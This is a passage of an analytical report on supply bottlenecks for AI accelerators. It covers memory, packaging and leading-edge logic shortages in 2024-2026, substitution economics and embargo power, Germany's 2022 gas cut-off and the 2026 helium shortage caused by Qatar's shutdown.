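Raising memory supply by half increases output by only a third, from 6 million to 8 million accelerators, because packaging then becomes the limit. Before this expansion, losing 2 million units of logic doesn't reduce output, because there is no memory to go with them. After it, the same loss reduces output by 1 million accelerators. An official predicting the effect of an embargo on part of the logic supply therefore has to know what else is short at the time.

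Losing all the logic would stop production in every row, so a company that makes all of it is a single point of failure even when it has spare capacity. The bottleneck determines how a small change in supply affects production, but working out the effect of a total loss requires the cut sets.

The rule also shows how much output falls after losing a supplier that is not a single point of failure. If a maker with 21 percent of the memory supply closed, the starting output would fall from 6 million to about 4.7 million.

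Prices follow from the same arithmetic. At the starting point, enough memory for one more accelerator lets the industry build one more, while extra logic adds nothing. A buyer who lacks only the memory may pay many times its normal price to avoid leaving the other parts idle. Such a price shows that the input is short now, but not whether its sellers could double their output in two years or whether anyone else could make it.

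### From packaging to memory

Epoch AI's component data show a bottleneck moving in this way. Epoch estimated how many chips Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon produced each quarter in 2024 and 2025, calculated how much logic, HBM and packaging those chips needed, and compared the totals with world supply.

Packaging was the main limit in late 2024 and early 2025, when the four designers took nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS output. TSMC was already expanding its CoWoS capacity, which rose from 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 35,000–40,000 a year later and 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025, according to analysts' estimates collected in Epoch AI's *Methodology*. The shortage eased during 2025, although the four designers still took about 80 to 85 percent of the supply.

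By then the chip designers were running short of HBM. In the second half of 2025 they used nearly all the HBM produced, and in May 2026 Epoch AI expected memory to remain the bottleneck through 2027. HBM production was still growing, with sales rising from about $18 billion in 2024 to $35 billion in 2025, but the designers' needs grew faster. Nvidia's B300 chip, for example, carries 288 gigabytes of HBM, while the earlier H200 carries 141.

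The designers' large share of the supply is weak evidence of a shortage by itself. Hardly anyone else buys HBM or CoWoS packaging, so the four biggest customers would take most of both even if there were plenty. The stronger evidence is that all three memory makers had effectively sold out, and that customers reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and the EUV machines for them.

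How much the packaging constraint eased is also uncertain. A separate estimate by Epoch AI puts the four designers' share of CoWoS above 90 percent for all of 2025. TSMC does not publish its packaging capacity, so Epoch AI estimated the months between analysts' year-end figures by assuming steady growth. Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes the annual totals as more reliable than the quarterly ones. The order of the bottlenecks is therefore more certain than the quarter in which memory replaced packaging.

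### Inputs shared with phones and computers

The same four designers used only about 11 percent of the world's leading-edge logic wafers in 2024 and 2025. Apple, Qualcomm and other companies bought most of the rest for phones, personal computers and networking equipment. TSMC's fabs were busy, but Epoch AI considers logic a "softer constraint" than memory or packaging because an AI chip designer that needed more wafers could outbid a phone maker instead of waiting for a new fab.

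If AI designers already use a share s of an input, they can increase their use by a factor of at most 1/s before someone has to build new capacity. That factor was about nine for logic, where their share was 11 percent, and 1.25 for CoWoS, where it was 80 percent. To double their use of logic, they would have needed about an eighth of everyone else's wafers, but they could not have doubled their use of CoWoS at once at any price. The real factor for logic was lower than nine, because other customers had contracts and a fab line set up for one generation of chips cannot immediately make another.

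This cushion shrinks as AI takes a larger share. Nvidia's Rubin chips use TSMC's 3-nanometre process, which phone makers also use, and Epoch AI predicted that logic would become a more serious bottleneck as a result. In April 2026, the market-research firm TrendForce (2026) was already describing 3-nanometre capacity as even more constrained. Nvidia had foreseen the shortage and reserved wafers, packaging, memory and specialised glass cloth in advance. Google had not secured some critical components in time, and the resulting shortages held back its growth. Two buyers in the same market can therefore face different bottlenecks, depending on what each has reserved.

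By September, 3-nanometre logic, 2-nanometre logic and CoWoS were all in short supply, according to *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026). TSMC does not normally add capacity to a generation of chips after reaching its target, but it made an exception for 3-nanometre. On the company's October earnings call, its chief executive, C.C. Wei, described new 3-nanometre fabs in Taiwan, the United States and Japan that should start production in 2027 and 2028 (transcript in 张, *台积电法说会*). In the meantime, TSMC was converting 5-nanometre tools to 3-nanometre work and getting more wafers out of its existing fabs, much as Harris and Ross expected a railway to run more trains on its remaining line.

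Phones brought in 21 percent of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, while high-performance computing, a category that includes AI chips, brought in 68 percent. AI chip designers can therefore still take wafers from phone makers, but there are fewer left to take.

### Packaging becomes scarce again

The relief in packaging did not last either. In July 2026 Wei called CoWoS capacity "extremely tight", as Wang (2026) reports in *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*. Analysts' estimates of the shortfall that June ranged from about 20 percent, in a press report relayed by TrendForce, to about 30 percent, in an interview with The Indian Express. Yet the year-end estimates that Epoch AI uses imply that TSMC's capacity will have grown about sevenfold from the end of 2023 to the end of 2026, to a level that would have more than met demand in 2023.

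Other limits appeared further along the production line. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* gives delivery times of up to eight months for new equipment, compared with three to six months before. Nvidia's Blackwell chips also reportedly need three to four times as long on the test machines as the previous generation, and Rubin chips could need seven times as long. Testing, which is rarely listed as an AI chokepoint, could delay finished accelerators for a while.

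The outlook for 2027 depends on how fast TSMC can expand. Its reported target is 227,000 CoWoS wafers a month, up from about 106,000 in 2026. The research firm DIGITIMES, cited in 聯合新聞網's *2027年先進封裝晶片由台積電主導 CoWoS 外溢帶動 OSAT 需求增5.5倍*, expects TSMC's customers to want an average of 180,000 a month. The target exceeds that demand, but if TSMC grows steadily and reaches it only at the end of the year, the 2027 average would be about 167,000. TrendForce, as quoted by SemiMedia, expects the shortage to ease only slightly in 2027, which seems reasonable given how close these figures are.

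### The memory shortage of 2026

The memory shortage spread far beyond AI. HBM is a specialised form of DRAM, the working memory in almost every computer and phone. The same three companies dominate both markets and can use much of their capacity for either. HBM needs considerably more wafers than ordinary DRAM for the same amount of memory, as TrendForce points out, so each wafer a maker moves to HBM removes more ordinary memory from the market than it adds in HBM.

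Total supply could not grow fast enough to make up the difference. The research firm IDC projected that DRAM supply would grow by 16 percent in 2026, according to The Wire China. TrendForce forecast that contract prices for ordinary DRAM would rise by 90 to 95 percent in the first quarter, after a rise of 45 to 50 percent in the previous quarter, according to Evertiq's *DRAMpocalypse* (2026). Together, the two increases would nearly triple the price. By September, a standard DDR5 memory chip cost $48 under contract, up from $8.70 in October 2025.

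TrendForce also expected DRAM revenue to rise from about $153 billion in 2025 to more than $618 billion in 2026, as Tech4Gamers reports in *DRAM Market Led by AI Demand Expected to Grow A Whopping 300%*. Combined with IDC's figure of 16 percent growth in supply, this implies an average price about three and a half times as high as in 2025, although some of the increase reflects a shift to more expensive products.

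Consumers paid part of the cost. Microsoft raised the price of its Xbox consoles by $100 to $150 in the summer, and Apple raised prices on the same day. Dell and HP also charged more for their computers. SK Hynix announced in October that its third-quarter operating profit was 80 percent of revenue (SK hynix, 2026).

AI companies had agreed HBM prices a year at a time, so those prices lagged behind when ordinary DRAM prices surged, and server memory modules became more profitable than HBM. As Wccftech explains in *Memory Giants Gain Pricing Power Over AI Firms*, memory makers could then demand more from HBM customers by threatening to move capacity to ordinary DRAM. TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (2026) predicted that HBM contract prices would multiply in 2027. AI designers can get more supply from capacity shared with other products, but only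 if they match what the other buyers would pay.

Unlike gallium, HBM makes up so much of an accelerator's cost that a price rise is noticeable. Epoch AI estimates that memory's share of component costs rose from 52 to 63 percent between 2024 and 2025.

Some customers have responded by using less HBM in each accelerator. SK Hynix's managers told investors that customers were switching from stacks of 12 memory chips to stacks of eight so they could build more accelerators from a limited supply, according to 董, in *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*. In the minimum rule, they are reducing aᵢ, the amount each accelerator needs, because they cannot increase cᵢ. Denser chips will make up for some of the lost storage.

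### How long the memory shortage may last

The memory makers expect a long shortage. SK Hynix forecasts that demand will exceed supply through 2030. Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029* reports that the company has long-term agreements with 14 major customers, which cover more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. Micron expects the market to be tighter in both years than in 2026. VGC's *Memory maker warns shortages will get worse in 2027* reports that Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, could not say when supply and demand would balance again.

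These companies benefit if customers believe that memory will stay scarce. Jason Chen, chief executive of the computer maker Acer, accuses most big suppliers of talking up the shortage to protect their margins, and expects mainstream component prices to start falling in the second half of 2027. The head of Team Group, which buys memory chips and sells modules, does not expect supply to meet demand before late 2028. Both forecasts appear in Tom's Hardware's *Team Group CEO warns memory crisis could reach point*.

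TrendForce's calculations support the sellers' claim that the shortage will last through 2027. It calculates that new DRAM fabs will not add much output until 2028, whatever companies decide now. Forecasts of a shortage in 2029 or 2030 deserve less trust. SK Hynix says it has effectively sold out through 2029, but that includes volumes still under negotiation, and customers in a shortage have a reason to ask for more than they need. Price rises are also already slowing. MegaObzor's *Дефицит оперативной памяти будет сохранен до конца 2026 года* reports that TrendForce expected ordinary DRAM prices to rise by 10 to 15 percent in the last quarter of 2026.

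High prices also give the makers the money to end the shortage. TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* estimates that the three companies will generate about $1.3 trillion in free cash flow from DRAM between 2026 and 2028. If they invest enough of it, they could cause a glut, a risk that Howell (2026) raises in *Beyond the Memory Cycle*. To avoid one, SK Hynix is building the shells of new fabs early but will open the clean rooms in stages and install tools only as demand requires, as 권 and 박 (2026) report in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판"*. The length of the shortage therefore depends partly on how cautiously the three companies expand. Plaintiffs in a class action accuse them of coordinating to restrict supply.

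### Temporary queues and lasting dependence

An analyst who listed AI chokepoints by looking for shortages would have put CoWoS first in January 2025 and HBM first at the end of that year. By September 2026, the list would also have included 3-nanometre logic. TSMC and ASML were the single points of failure in the simplified six-firm graph throughout this period. Many entries on the list would have been queues, which existing suppliers could shorten by building more factories.

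Shortening a queue doesn't make customers less dependent on the supplier. TSMC could add enough packaging capacity to meet every order and still be able to stop production by withdrawing that capacity.

A long queue can weaken a supplier's hold because it gives customers a reason to look elsewhere. Shortages of memory and of TSMC's CoWoS packaging have led some customers to do so. DIGITIMES expects demand for CoWoS-like packaging at two outside firms, ASE and Amkor, to reach 466,000 wafers in 2027, 5.5 times the 2026 figure. Most of that increase comes from server processors rather than accelerators, but Amazon plans to use Intel's packaging for some of its Trainium 3 AI chips. Majestic Labs, a start-up, is designing an AI processor that needs neither CoWoS nor expensive memory, and some computer makers are reportedly considering Chinese memory.

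Yet a chosen buyer is also easier to cut off during a shortage. Chinese companies were major customers for HBM until the United States restricted sales to them at the end of 2024. They stockpiled ahead of the controls, and Samsung alone shipped them an estimated $1.4 billion worth that December. Epoch AI estimates that world HBM sales fell from $7.5 billion in the last quarter of 2024 to $6.5 billion in the first quarter of 2025, then recovered to $7.9 billion in the second as American designers bought more. In a glut, the memory makers would have had much more trouble replacing their Chinese customers, and Washington would probably have met more resistance from South Korea.

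## Substitutability: when a cut is hard

A company that loses a supplier looks for another one, redesigns its product to need less of the missing input, or pays someone to build a new factory. Whether a cut gives anybody lasting control depends on how quickly and cheaply the company can do one of these things. Cut sets and capacity figures do not show how long the damage would last.

### Time, cost and output

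The literature has no settled definition of a "hard" cut set. A workable one needs a time T, a cost C and a level of output Q. A minimal cut set is hard if, after its loss, nobody can restore output to Q within T while spending no more than C. Otherwise it is soft.

Suppose all three memory makers buy a chemical from one plant, and the plant burns down. A rival could convert an existing line within six months for $200 million and supply 30 percent of the plant's former output. Replacing the whole plant would take four years and $3 billion. The cut is hard for a planner who needs half of the memory output back within six months, whatever the budget. It is soft for a planner who has six years and $5 billion, or who needs only a quarter of the memory output back within six months.

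The time limit matters because most inputs become easier to replace as time passes, which economists call the Le Chatelier principle. *The Power of Substitution* (Moll, Schularick and Zachmann, 2023) gives the example of a glass-melting furnace. Its owner probably can't switch it from natural gas to fuel oil overnight, but can with enough notice, and some German glassmakers have. *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks* (Elliott and Jackson, 2025) cites statistical evidence from natural disasters. One study looked at firms quarter by quarter and found their inputs were complements, so losing one made the others less useful. Another followed firms for a year after Japan's 2011 earthquake and found that inputs had become weak substitutes.

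The cost limit depends on who is paying. A cut that is hard for a company that must make a profit may be soft for a government that treats the input as a matter of national security. The output level depends on the unit used to measure it. If a country replaces its lost accelerators one for one with chips half as fast, it restores the number of accelerators but only half of the lost computing power.

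### The elasticity of substitution

The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures how readily other inputs replace a scarce one. It is the percentage by which buyers change the ratio of two inputs when the relative price of those inputs changes by 1 percent. At σ = 0 the proportions are fixed, as in the minimum rule for logic, memory and packaging. The constant-elasticity (CES) production function covers that case and easier ones:

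y = [θ·g^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − θ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here g is the fraction of the usual supply that remains, θ is the input's usual share of costs, and y is output as a fraction of its usual level, with all other inputs unchanged. If an input accounts for 5 percent of costs and half its supply disappears, output falls by about 5 percent at σ = 0.5, because both exponents equal −1 and y = 1/(0.05/0.5 + 0.95) = 1/1.05. The table gives the loss of output for other cases.

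| Supply lost | σ = 0 | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 31% | 5% | 3% |
| 90% | 90% | 86% | 31% | 7% |
| 99% | 99% | 99% | 83% | 9% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 10% |

Even a very low elasticity of substitution (σ) greatly reduces the output lost to a modest shortage. Moll and colleagues considered a 20 percent fall in Germany's natural gas supply, with the cost share of gas set at 1 percent. Output would fall by 20 percent with fixed proportions, but by only 2.7 percent at σ = 0.05.

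That protection weakens as the shortage grows. If Germany had lost half of its gas, the same formula and elasticity would give an output loss of 36 percent. An economy can apparently absorb the first part of a shortage with small adjustments, but at such a low elasticity it soon runs out of them.

The loss also depends on the input's cost share, except when proportions are fixed. Doubling the share of gas to 2 percent would raise the loss from 2.7 to 4.5 percent. HBM's share is much larger, at about 63 percent of the leading designers' spending on components. Losing half the supply of an input with that share would reduce output by 39 percent at σ = 0.5, compared with 5 percent in the table.

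### Total and leaky cuts

A complete loss of the input, shown in the bottom row of the table, differs in kind from the cases above it. If σ is 1 or less, output falls to zero, however small the input's share of costs. If σ is above 1, buyers can manage without the input, but at a higher cost.

This makes blocking the last few percent of supply unusually important in an embargo. At σ = 0.5, the first 1 percent of supply to slip through restores 17 percent of output, and 10 percent restores 69 percent. At σ = 0.1, a 10 percent leak would restore only 14 percent. Governments can therefore tolerate some smuggling of an input that is nearly impossible to replace, but not of one that buyers can use more sparingly.

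In *Economic Power in International Trade*, Bhattathiripad and Veetil (2026) model embargoes among 80 economies with 50 industries each. They assume that a fraction of each banned trade flow always continues. Buyers try to replace the rest from their other suppliers of the same input, in proportion to what each already sells them, but some never find a replacement. Prices stay fixed in the short run, so sellers ration what they have.

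Bhattathiripad and Veetil calculated the effects of a break between every pair of countries, 3,160 in all. In the median pair, one side would lose more than four times as much as the other, relative to the size of its economy. Vietnam would lose about a tenth of its economic activity in a break with China, while China would lose a fraction of a percent. Most of this imbalance comes from size, because the same dollar loss is a smaller share of a larger economy. With only 50 industries, the model cannot separate EUV machines from other machinery, so it is better suited to a general trade war than a chip embargo.

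### Why a cheap input threatens through its absence

Akimitsu's point about gallium, that the danger is losing access to it rather than paying more for it, applies to any cheap input. A chipmaker that would pay a hundred times the usual price for a few kilograms of metal can often find some, whether from a stockpile, a less urgent user or a smuggler. The danger is greatest when nobody else makes the input at any price, or when a government can stop the people who have it from selling.

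Elliott and Jackson show that losing an input can cost far more than the input's price. A basic chip may sell for a few cents, but a carmaker that cannot get the right one cannot finish the car. They consider a 5 percent fall in the supply of integrated circuits, a market worth about $500 billion. In the long run, producers find other ways to make the circuits and buyers pay about 5 percent more, which costs $25 billion. In the short run, output of all the final goods that contain the circuits falls by 5 percent. Those goods are worth about $5 trillion, so the loss is $250 billion, ten times as much.

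The $250 billion is an upper bound, which applies if, for example, the shortage hits all circuit makers equally. Manufacturers would lose less if some of them could turn to unaffected suppliers, or if rising prices moved the scarce circuits to the most valuable products. Elliott and Jackson also argue that economists cannot reproduce a stoppage just by lowering the elasticity in a standard model, because the model still assumes that prices move until supply matches demand. In a real stoppage, existing contracts keep prices from adjusting, and workers and machines stand idle.

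When an input is scarce but still available, manufacturers tend to use less of it in each product, which Akimitsu calls thrifting, and seldom replace it altogether. They now use nearly 30 percent less rare-earth material per unit than in 2010. The US Department of Energy estimates that a doubling of the price would reduce the heavy rare earths in certain magnets by about 43 percent, which implies an elasticity of roughly 0.8. Manufacturers have not switched from copper to aluminium, even though copper has cost more than three and a half times as much for most of the past five years and analysts expected them to switch at a ratio of three.

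The memory customers who moved from stacks of 12 chips to stacks of eight were also thrifting. Thrifting works well against a leaky cut but not at all against a total one, because a magnet with 43 percent less of an element still needs the other 57 percent.

### Market share and power

If a small leak can restore so much output, a small independent supplier should be able to too. *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) works this out for a dominant country that threatens to withhold its exports. It measures the dominant country's power over a target by what the target would lose without those exports, since that loss limits what the dominant country can demand.

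Suppose that the dominant country controls a share ω of the target's imports of some type of product. If it withholds them, the effective price of that group of imports is multiplied by:

(1 / (1 − ω))^(1/(σ−1))

In this formula σ is the elasticity between suppliers in different foreign countries, and it must be above 1. The multiple grows without limit as ω approaches 100 percent. Clayton and colleagues use an elasticity of 1.78 for financial services and 6 for everything else, which gives the following multiples.

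| Share of imports controlled | Financial services | Goods and other services |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8 | 1.4 |
| 85% | 11 | 1.5 |
| 90% | 19 | 1.6 |
| 95% | 47 | 1.8 |
| 99% | 370 | 2.5 |

The target's total loss is much smaller than these multiples suggest, because it can turn to domestic suppliers and because the product may be a small part of its spending. In finance, a fall in the controlled share from 95 to 85 percent removes about three-quarters of the price increase. Clayton and colleagues conclude that power rises disproportionately as one supplier's share of the market approaches 100 percent, and that a target can gain a lot of security by slightly diversifying its sources for a few inputs.

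*Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* (2026), an essay by the same economists for the International Monetary Fund's magazine, argues more boldly that a medium-sized economy can withstand much of the pressure from a dominant power if an alternative supplier has even 10 percent of the market. Their example is Russia, which developed its own payment system and connected to Chinese ones after the first Western sanctions in 2014. They think this helps explain why the financial sanctions of 2022 had a somewhat muted effect. A single case cannot show how much of Russia's resilience came from payments, so the 10 percent figure rests more on the model than on evidence.

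### Does a 10 percent rival work for chips?

The model covers the medium run, when buyers have had time to rearrange their purchases. It also assumes that the target is too small to affect world prices, so the target can buy as much as it wants from the alternative supplier at the usual price. A payment network can probably take on another country's banks fairly easily, but a chipmaker already running at full capacity can take on a new customer only by dropping an old one.

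If an independent rival made 10 percent of the world's accelerators, a country that normally buys 3 percent of world output could in principle get everything it needs from that rival. A country that normally buys 30 percent could replace at most a third of its purchases, even if the rival stopped supplying all its other customers. China, the main target of the existing chip controls, has a large economy, so its position is closer to that of the second country.

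The rival must also match the quality of what the target has lost. A payment network with fewer members is less useful, but the payments it completes work as well as any others. An inferior accelerator, however, uses up other scarce inputs. If a rival's chip does a quarter of the calculations but needs the same amount of HBM, a buyer limited by memory gets a quarter of the computing power, however many of the rival's logic chips are available.

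The elasticity of 6 is not much help here, because it covers everything outside finance, from clothing to machine tools. Clayton and colleagues acknowledge that such broad categories can hide dependence on particular inputs. For leading-edge chips and the tools that make them, the elasticity between suppliers is probably closer to that of finance, or lower. If so, the main result carries over, and the first adequate rival would weaken a dominant supplier more than any later one. But a 10 percent market share does not reliably show that a rival is adequate, and the rival also has to be politically independent. Micron, an American company, has 21 percent of the HBM market, which is little help to a country under American sanctions.

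### The German gas debate

Before 2022, arguments about substitution were usually between engineers, who knew that a particular plant could not run without a particular input, and economists, who expected people to find ways around the problem. Germany's loss of Russian gas tested both views.

In 2021 Germany imported about 55 percent of its gas from Russia. Most of its gas came by pipeline, and it had no terminal of its own for liquefied gas. Soon after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, economists including Moll and Schularick predicted that an immediate cut-off would reduce output by 1 to 3 percent in the first year. Studies financed by trade unions and business associations predicted losses of 6 to 12 percent. The head of the chemical company BASF asked whether Germans wanted to "destroy our entire economy", and the chancellor, Olaf Scholz, called the economists' use of mathematical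 models irresponsible.

Germany kept buying, but Russia began cutting deliveries through its main pipeline in June and stopped them completely at the end of August. Germany's output still grew by nearly 2 percent over 2022 as a whole, although it shrank by 0.4 percent in the last quarter and then stagnated.

Moll and colleagues trace this result to adjustments at many points. Importers bought more gas from other countries, including American liquefied gas that arrived through Dutch terminals. From July 2022 to March 2023, Germany used about 20 percent less gas than in previous years. Industry cut its use by 26 percent and households by 17 percent. Some factories switched fuels, and others imported gas-intensive products, such as ammonia, instead of making them. Production in energy-intensive industries fell by up to 20 percent, but total industrial production hardly declined, so the feared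 chain reaction from glass to bottles to medicines did not happen.

Krebs (2023), in *The Energy Crisis in Germany*, objects that output should be compared with what it would have been without the crisis. Germany was expecting a strong recovery from the pandemic, but in the year after the invasion, output was 4.3 percent below the forecast its leading economic institutes had made that spring. By the same method, the loss was 2.5 percent in the pandemic and 5.8 percent in the financial crisis. Workers did worse than the output figures suggest. Real wages fell by 4 percent in 2022, the largest drop since records began in 1950, partly because Germany's bill for imported energy almost doubled.

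Krebs also disputes how much substitution took place. According to an analysis by the institutes, lower production accounted for two-thirds of the gas saved by industry outside the energy sector, and fuel switching and greater efficiency for only a third. Mild weather accounted for about six percentage points of the 17 percent fall in national gas use. Weak Asian demand left more liquefied gas for Europe. Krebs argues that with an immediate embargo and less luck, Germany could have faced the shortage the pessimists feared. Moll and colleagues calculate that after a cut-off in March, German gas storage would still have been about 25 percent full at the end of the winter, but they assume consumption would have been the same.

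Moll and Schularick were defending their own forecast, and Krebs had written one of the most pessimistic studies for the trade union federation, so neither side is a neutral judge. The 4.3 percent figure falls between the optimists' and pessimists' ranges, and it includes the war's other economic effects, such as greater uncertainty. The optimists were more accurate about the economy as a whole, although they had less to say about who would bear the cost, and the engineers were largely right about individual plants.

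Both can be right because substitution gets easier as you move from single firms to the whole economy. Moll and colleagues cite a 1955 result by the economist Hendrik Houthakker, who showed that firms that each use inputs in fixed proportions can add up to an economy with an elasticity of substitution of 1. A German ammonia plant has few alternatives to gas, but German farmers can import ammonia.

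### Where chipmaking fits

Gas is a uniform product with many sellers, so Norwegian gas can replace Russian gas. Only ASML sells EUV machines, and a fab that lacks one class of machine has little use for extra machines of another class. Germany's most valuable alternative was trade with friendly countries, but a country under chip sanctions may find that the same governments restrict machines, memory and finished accelerators together. These differences favour the engineer's view for chips.

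Other features support the economist's view. Unlike the gas Germany burned, a lithography machine lasts for years, so a ban on new machines limits a fab's expansion before it reduces production. Chip designers can use less memory in each accelerator or take wafers from phone makers. SMIC reportedly made seven-nanometre chips without EUV. A company without its own accelerators may be able to rent computing power abroad, and better algorithms can do more with existing chips.

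Most of these adjustments take time or sacrifice quality, so the answer depends on the three numbers in the definition. The elasticity is probably close to zero for a leading-edge fab that has to restore full production in six months, and probably much higher for a country that wants more computing power within six years and will accept slower chips at a higher cost. The answer also depends on whose output is measured. In its first year, an embargo on accelerators might barely affect a country's total economic output but still prevent its companies from training the largest models.

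### Measuring lock-in from trade data

Researchers at NSDPI, a national-security institute at the University of Virginia, have tried to use trade statistics to find hard cuts before anyone closes them. Their *Microelectronics Supply Chain Analysis* (2025) combines network analysis and machine learning to look for countries that have a large effect on trade in the raw materials for microelectronics and whose exports also follow an unusual pattern. They reason that a country with both features would be difficult to replace. They then examine the highest-ranked countries individually and look for possible substitutes.

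The method picks out the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Turkey, the United States and Japan. The researchers admit that it underestimates China, which is a serious weakness in a study of these materials because China produces 99 percent of gallium. A companion analysis by NSDPI uses United Nations trade data from 2017 to 2024 to rank countries by the shock that removing them would cause. It finds that the United States and China both depend heavily on Brazil, which rarely appears on lists of chip chokepoints.

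Trade figures can mislead analysts about how hard a supplier is to replace. They record past purchases, and a buyer may have stayed with one supplier because of habit, price or an old investment rather than because it had no choice. Germany's import statistics for 2021, for example, would have made Russian gas look almost irreplaceable. Trade figures can also make a unique supplier look like one of many if a customs category mixes ordinary and specialised products. To separate habit from real constraint, an analyst needs to know what buyers did when a supply stopped.

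## Alternative suppliers: what happened when materials were cut off

Chipmakers have suddenly lost part of their supply of several materials since 2010, usually after somebody warned that the missing material had no substitute.

A warning that an input is irreplaceable can mean that no other material will do the job, or that no other supplier can provide it. In a dependency graph, a fab is an AND node because it needs helium along with all its other inputs, while helium is an OR node because any of several countries can supply it. Most claims that an input is irreplaceable are about the material, and they are often correct, but when a shortage is resolved, it is usually because another supplier provides the same material.

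### The loss of Qatar's helium

Fabs use helium to cool wafers, carry reactive gases and find leaks in vacuum chambers. In CBS News' *Helium in short supply as Iran war continues, with spot prices tripling*, Surya Iyer, president of the American chipmaker Polar Semiconductor, estimates that 40 to 50 percent of the machines in its factory use the gas in some way. The supply of helium depends on the natural gas industry, which produces nearly all of it as a by-product and makes its money from natural gas.

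Qatar produced about 63 million of the world's 190 million cubic metres of helium in 2025, at its Ras Laffan gas complex. Iranian attacks shut the complex around the start of March 2026, and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz trapped helium ready to ship. The market lost about 30 percent of its supply within days. Missile strikes that month also destroyed about 17 percent of Qatar's capacity to export liquefied natural gas (LNG), according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. overtakes Middle East as LNG supplier to Korea*.

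The biggest chipmaking countries were among the most exposed to the Qatari helium shutdown. South Korea bought 64.7 percent of its helium from Qatar in 2025 (Tom's Hardware, *Qatar helium shutdown puts chip supply chain on a two-week clock*). Taiwan took nearly 88 percent of its rare-gas imports from Qatar that year, up from 46 percent four years earlier (Hsiao, 2026, *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*).

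### Warnings and reassurances

Some early forecasts were that fabs would run short of helium within weeks. Tom's Hardware's *The global helium shortage is a direct threat* described four uses of helium in chipmaking and found no viable substitute for any of them. It quoted a consultant who estimated that chipmakers could store about six weeks' supply. Liquid helium slowly warms and boils away, so sellers normally have to move it within 45 days of liquefying it. About 200 of the special containers used to carry it were stuck near the strait. Phil Kornbluth, another helium consultant, warned that if the outage lasted more than two weeks, distributors might spend months moving equipment and requalifying suppliers.

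Other experts, interviewed by Fortune (2026) in March, thought a full-blown crisis unlikely because gas companies serve critical industries first. In April, Oxford Economics' *Chip sector has enough helium, for now* (2026) reported no immediate threat to production. TSMC's finance chief told investors that the company had several suppliers and a safety stock, according to ARY News' *TSMC says war not expected to impact material supply in 'near term'* (2026), and SK Hynix saw "almost no chance" of being affected. Both companies had a reason to reassure people, but they seem to have been right.

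The optimists and pessimists largely agreed about helium itself. Neon is also unreactive and could do some of the cooling, but the physicist Moses Chan suggests in Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) that it might cost 10,000 times as much. The pessimists were right that fabs could not switch gases, but they gave too little weight to the other helium sellers and to the other buyers who would have to go without before fabs did.

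### How chipmakers stayed supplied

Helium stocks covered the first few months. South Korea had enough until at least June, according to a Reuters report cited in Axios' *Iran war deflates critical helium production supplies* (2026). Gas suppliers also drew on reserves in underground salt caverns, two in the United States and one in Germany. The market had begun the year with a small surplus, as supply was about 184 million cubic metres and demand was 170 million, according to Edison Investment Research's *The Iran war may have triggered the next global supply shock*.

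The United States no longer had a public helium reserve to release. Congress ordered the reserve's privatisation in 2013, and the government completed the sale to the gas company Messer in 2024 (St. John, *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors*, 2026).

Chipmakers also had a favoured place in the queue. They use about a fifth of the world's helium, and Physics Today puts them at the top of the order for allocations, together with medical imaging. Suppose that a favoured group normally uses a fraction u of the supply, and that a fraction L disappears. The group loses nothing if everyone else cuts back by:

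L / (1 − u)

With L = 0.3 and u = 0.2, other users would have to give up 37.5 percent of their helium. The surplus and the stocks made the actual figure smaller, but some users still lost a lot. One supplier offered a University of Chicago laboratory half the helium it had used the year before, and the laboratory's staff had to consider which superconducting magnets to sacrifice.

Priority alone was not enough, because fabs need exceptionally pure gas. Rich Brooke, a former gas executive, told CBS News that Asian chipmakers had traditionally approved only two sources, Qatar and the American company Exxon. They turned to the United States, whose helium exports had risen by 70 percent by October. According to customs figures reported by 张, the American share of Taiwan's imports of helium and other inert gases rose from under 4 percent in 2025 to nearly 60 percent in the first half of 2026.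 The American share of South Korea's imports rose from about 28 percent to nearly 56 percent in the first five months. The 2026 figures include January and February, before the war, so the change from March onwards must have been even sharper.

The new supply cost more. Spot prices doubled in the first weeks, according to Gas Processing News' *Helium prices soar as Qatar LNG halt exposes fragile supply chain* (2026), and had tripled by October. Customers with contracts probably faced smaller increases. The Japanese supplier Nippon Sanso raised its prices by just over 30 percent from July (Chiang, *Nippon Sanso raises helium prices over 30%*, 2026). Helium is a small part of a chip's cost, so chipmakers could outbid balloon sellers and universities fairly easily.

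Recycling helium is a slower remedy because a fab has to install the equipment first. Several Chinese companies are developing systems that recover up to 98 percent of the helium. A fab that recovered 98 percent of all the helium it used would need to buy only a fiftieth as much, but there is little evidence that recycling made much difference in 2026.

South Korea also replaced much of its lost natural gas this way. Its LNG imports from the Middle East fell by 4.7 million tons in the first nine months of 2026, while those from North America rose by 4.0 million tons. Its total LNG imports fell by only 6.4 percent.

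### Exporters that kept their helium

A shortage can make alternative suppliers less willing to sell. Russia imposed temporary controls on helium exports in April to protect its own users. China followed on July 10 with a temporary export ban, which its commerce ministry said was meant to secure domestic supply (MOFCOM, 2026).

China produces less than 2 percent of the world's helium and imports about 85 percent of what it uses. But its companies had begun buying Russian helium and reselling some of it abroad, including in Europe, according to The Straits Times' *China temporarily bans helium exports as US-Iran tensions flare again* (2026). The export ban cut off little of East Asia's supply, since China's share of inert-gas imports had already fallen to about 5 percent in Taiwan and below 4 percent in South Korea and Japan.

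The episode still weakens the argument that a rival supplier with 10 percent of a market can protect a buyer, because two of the possible rivals wanted the material for themselves.

### Chip production during the shortage

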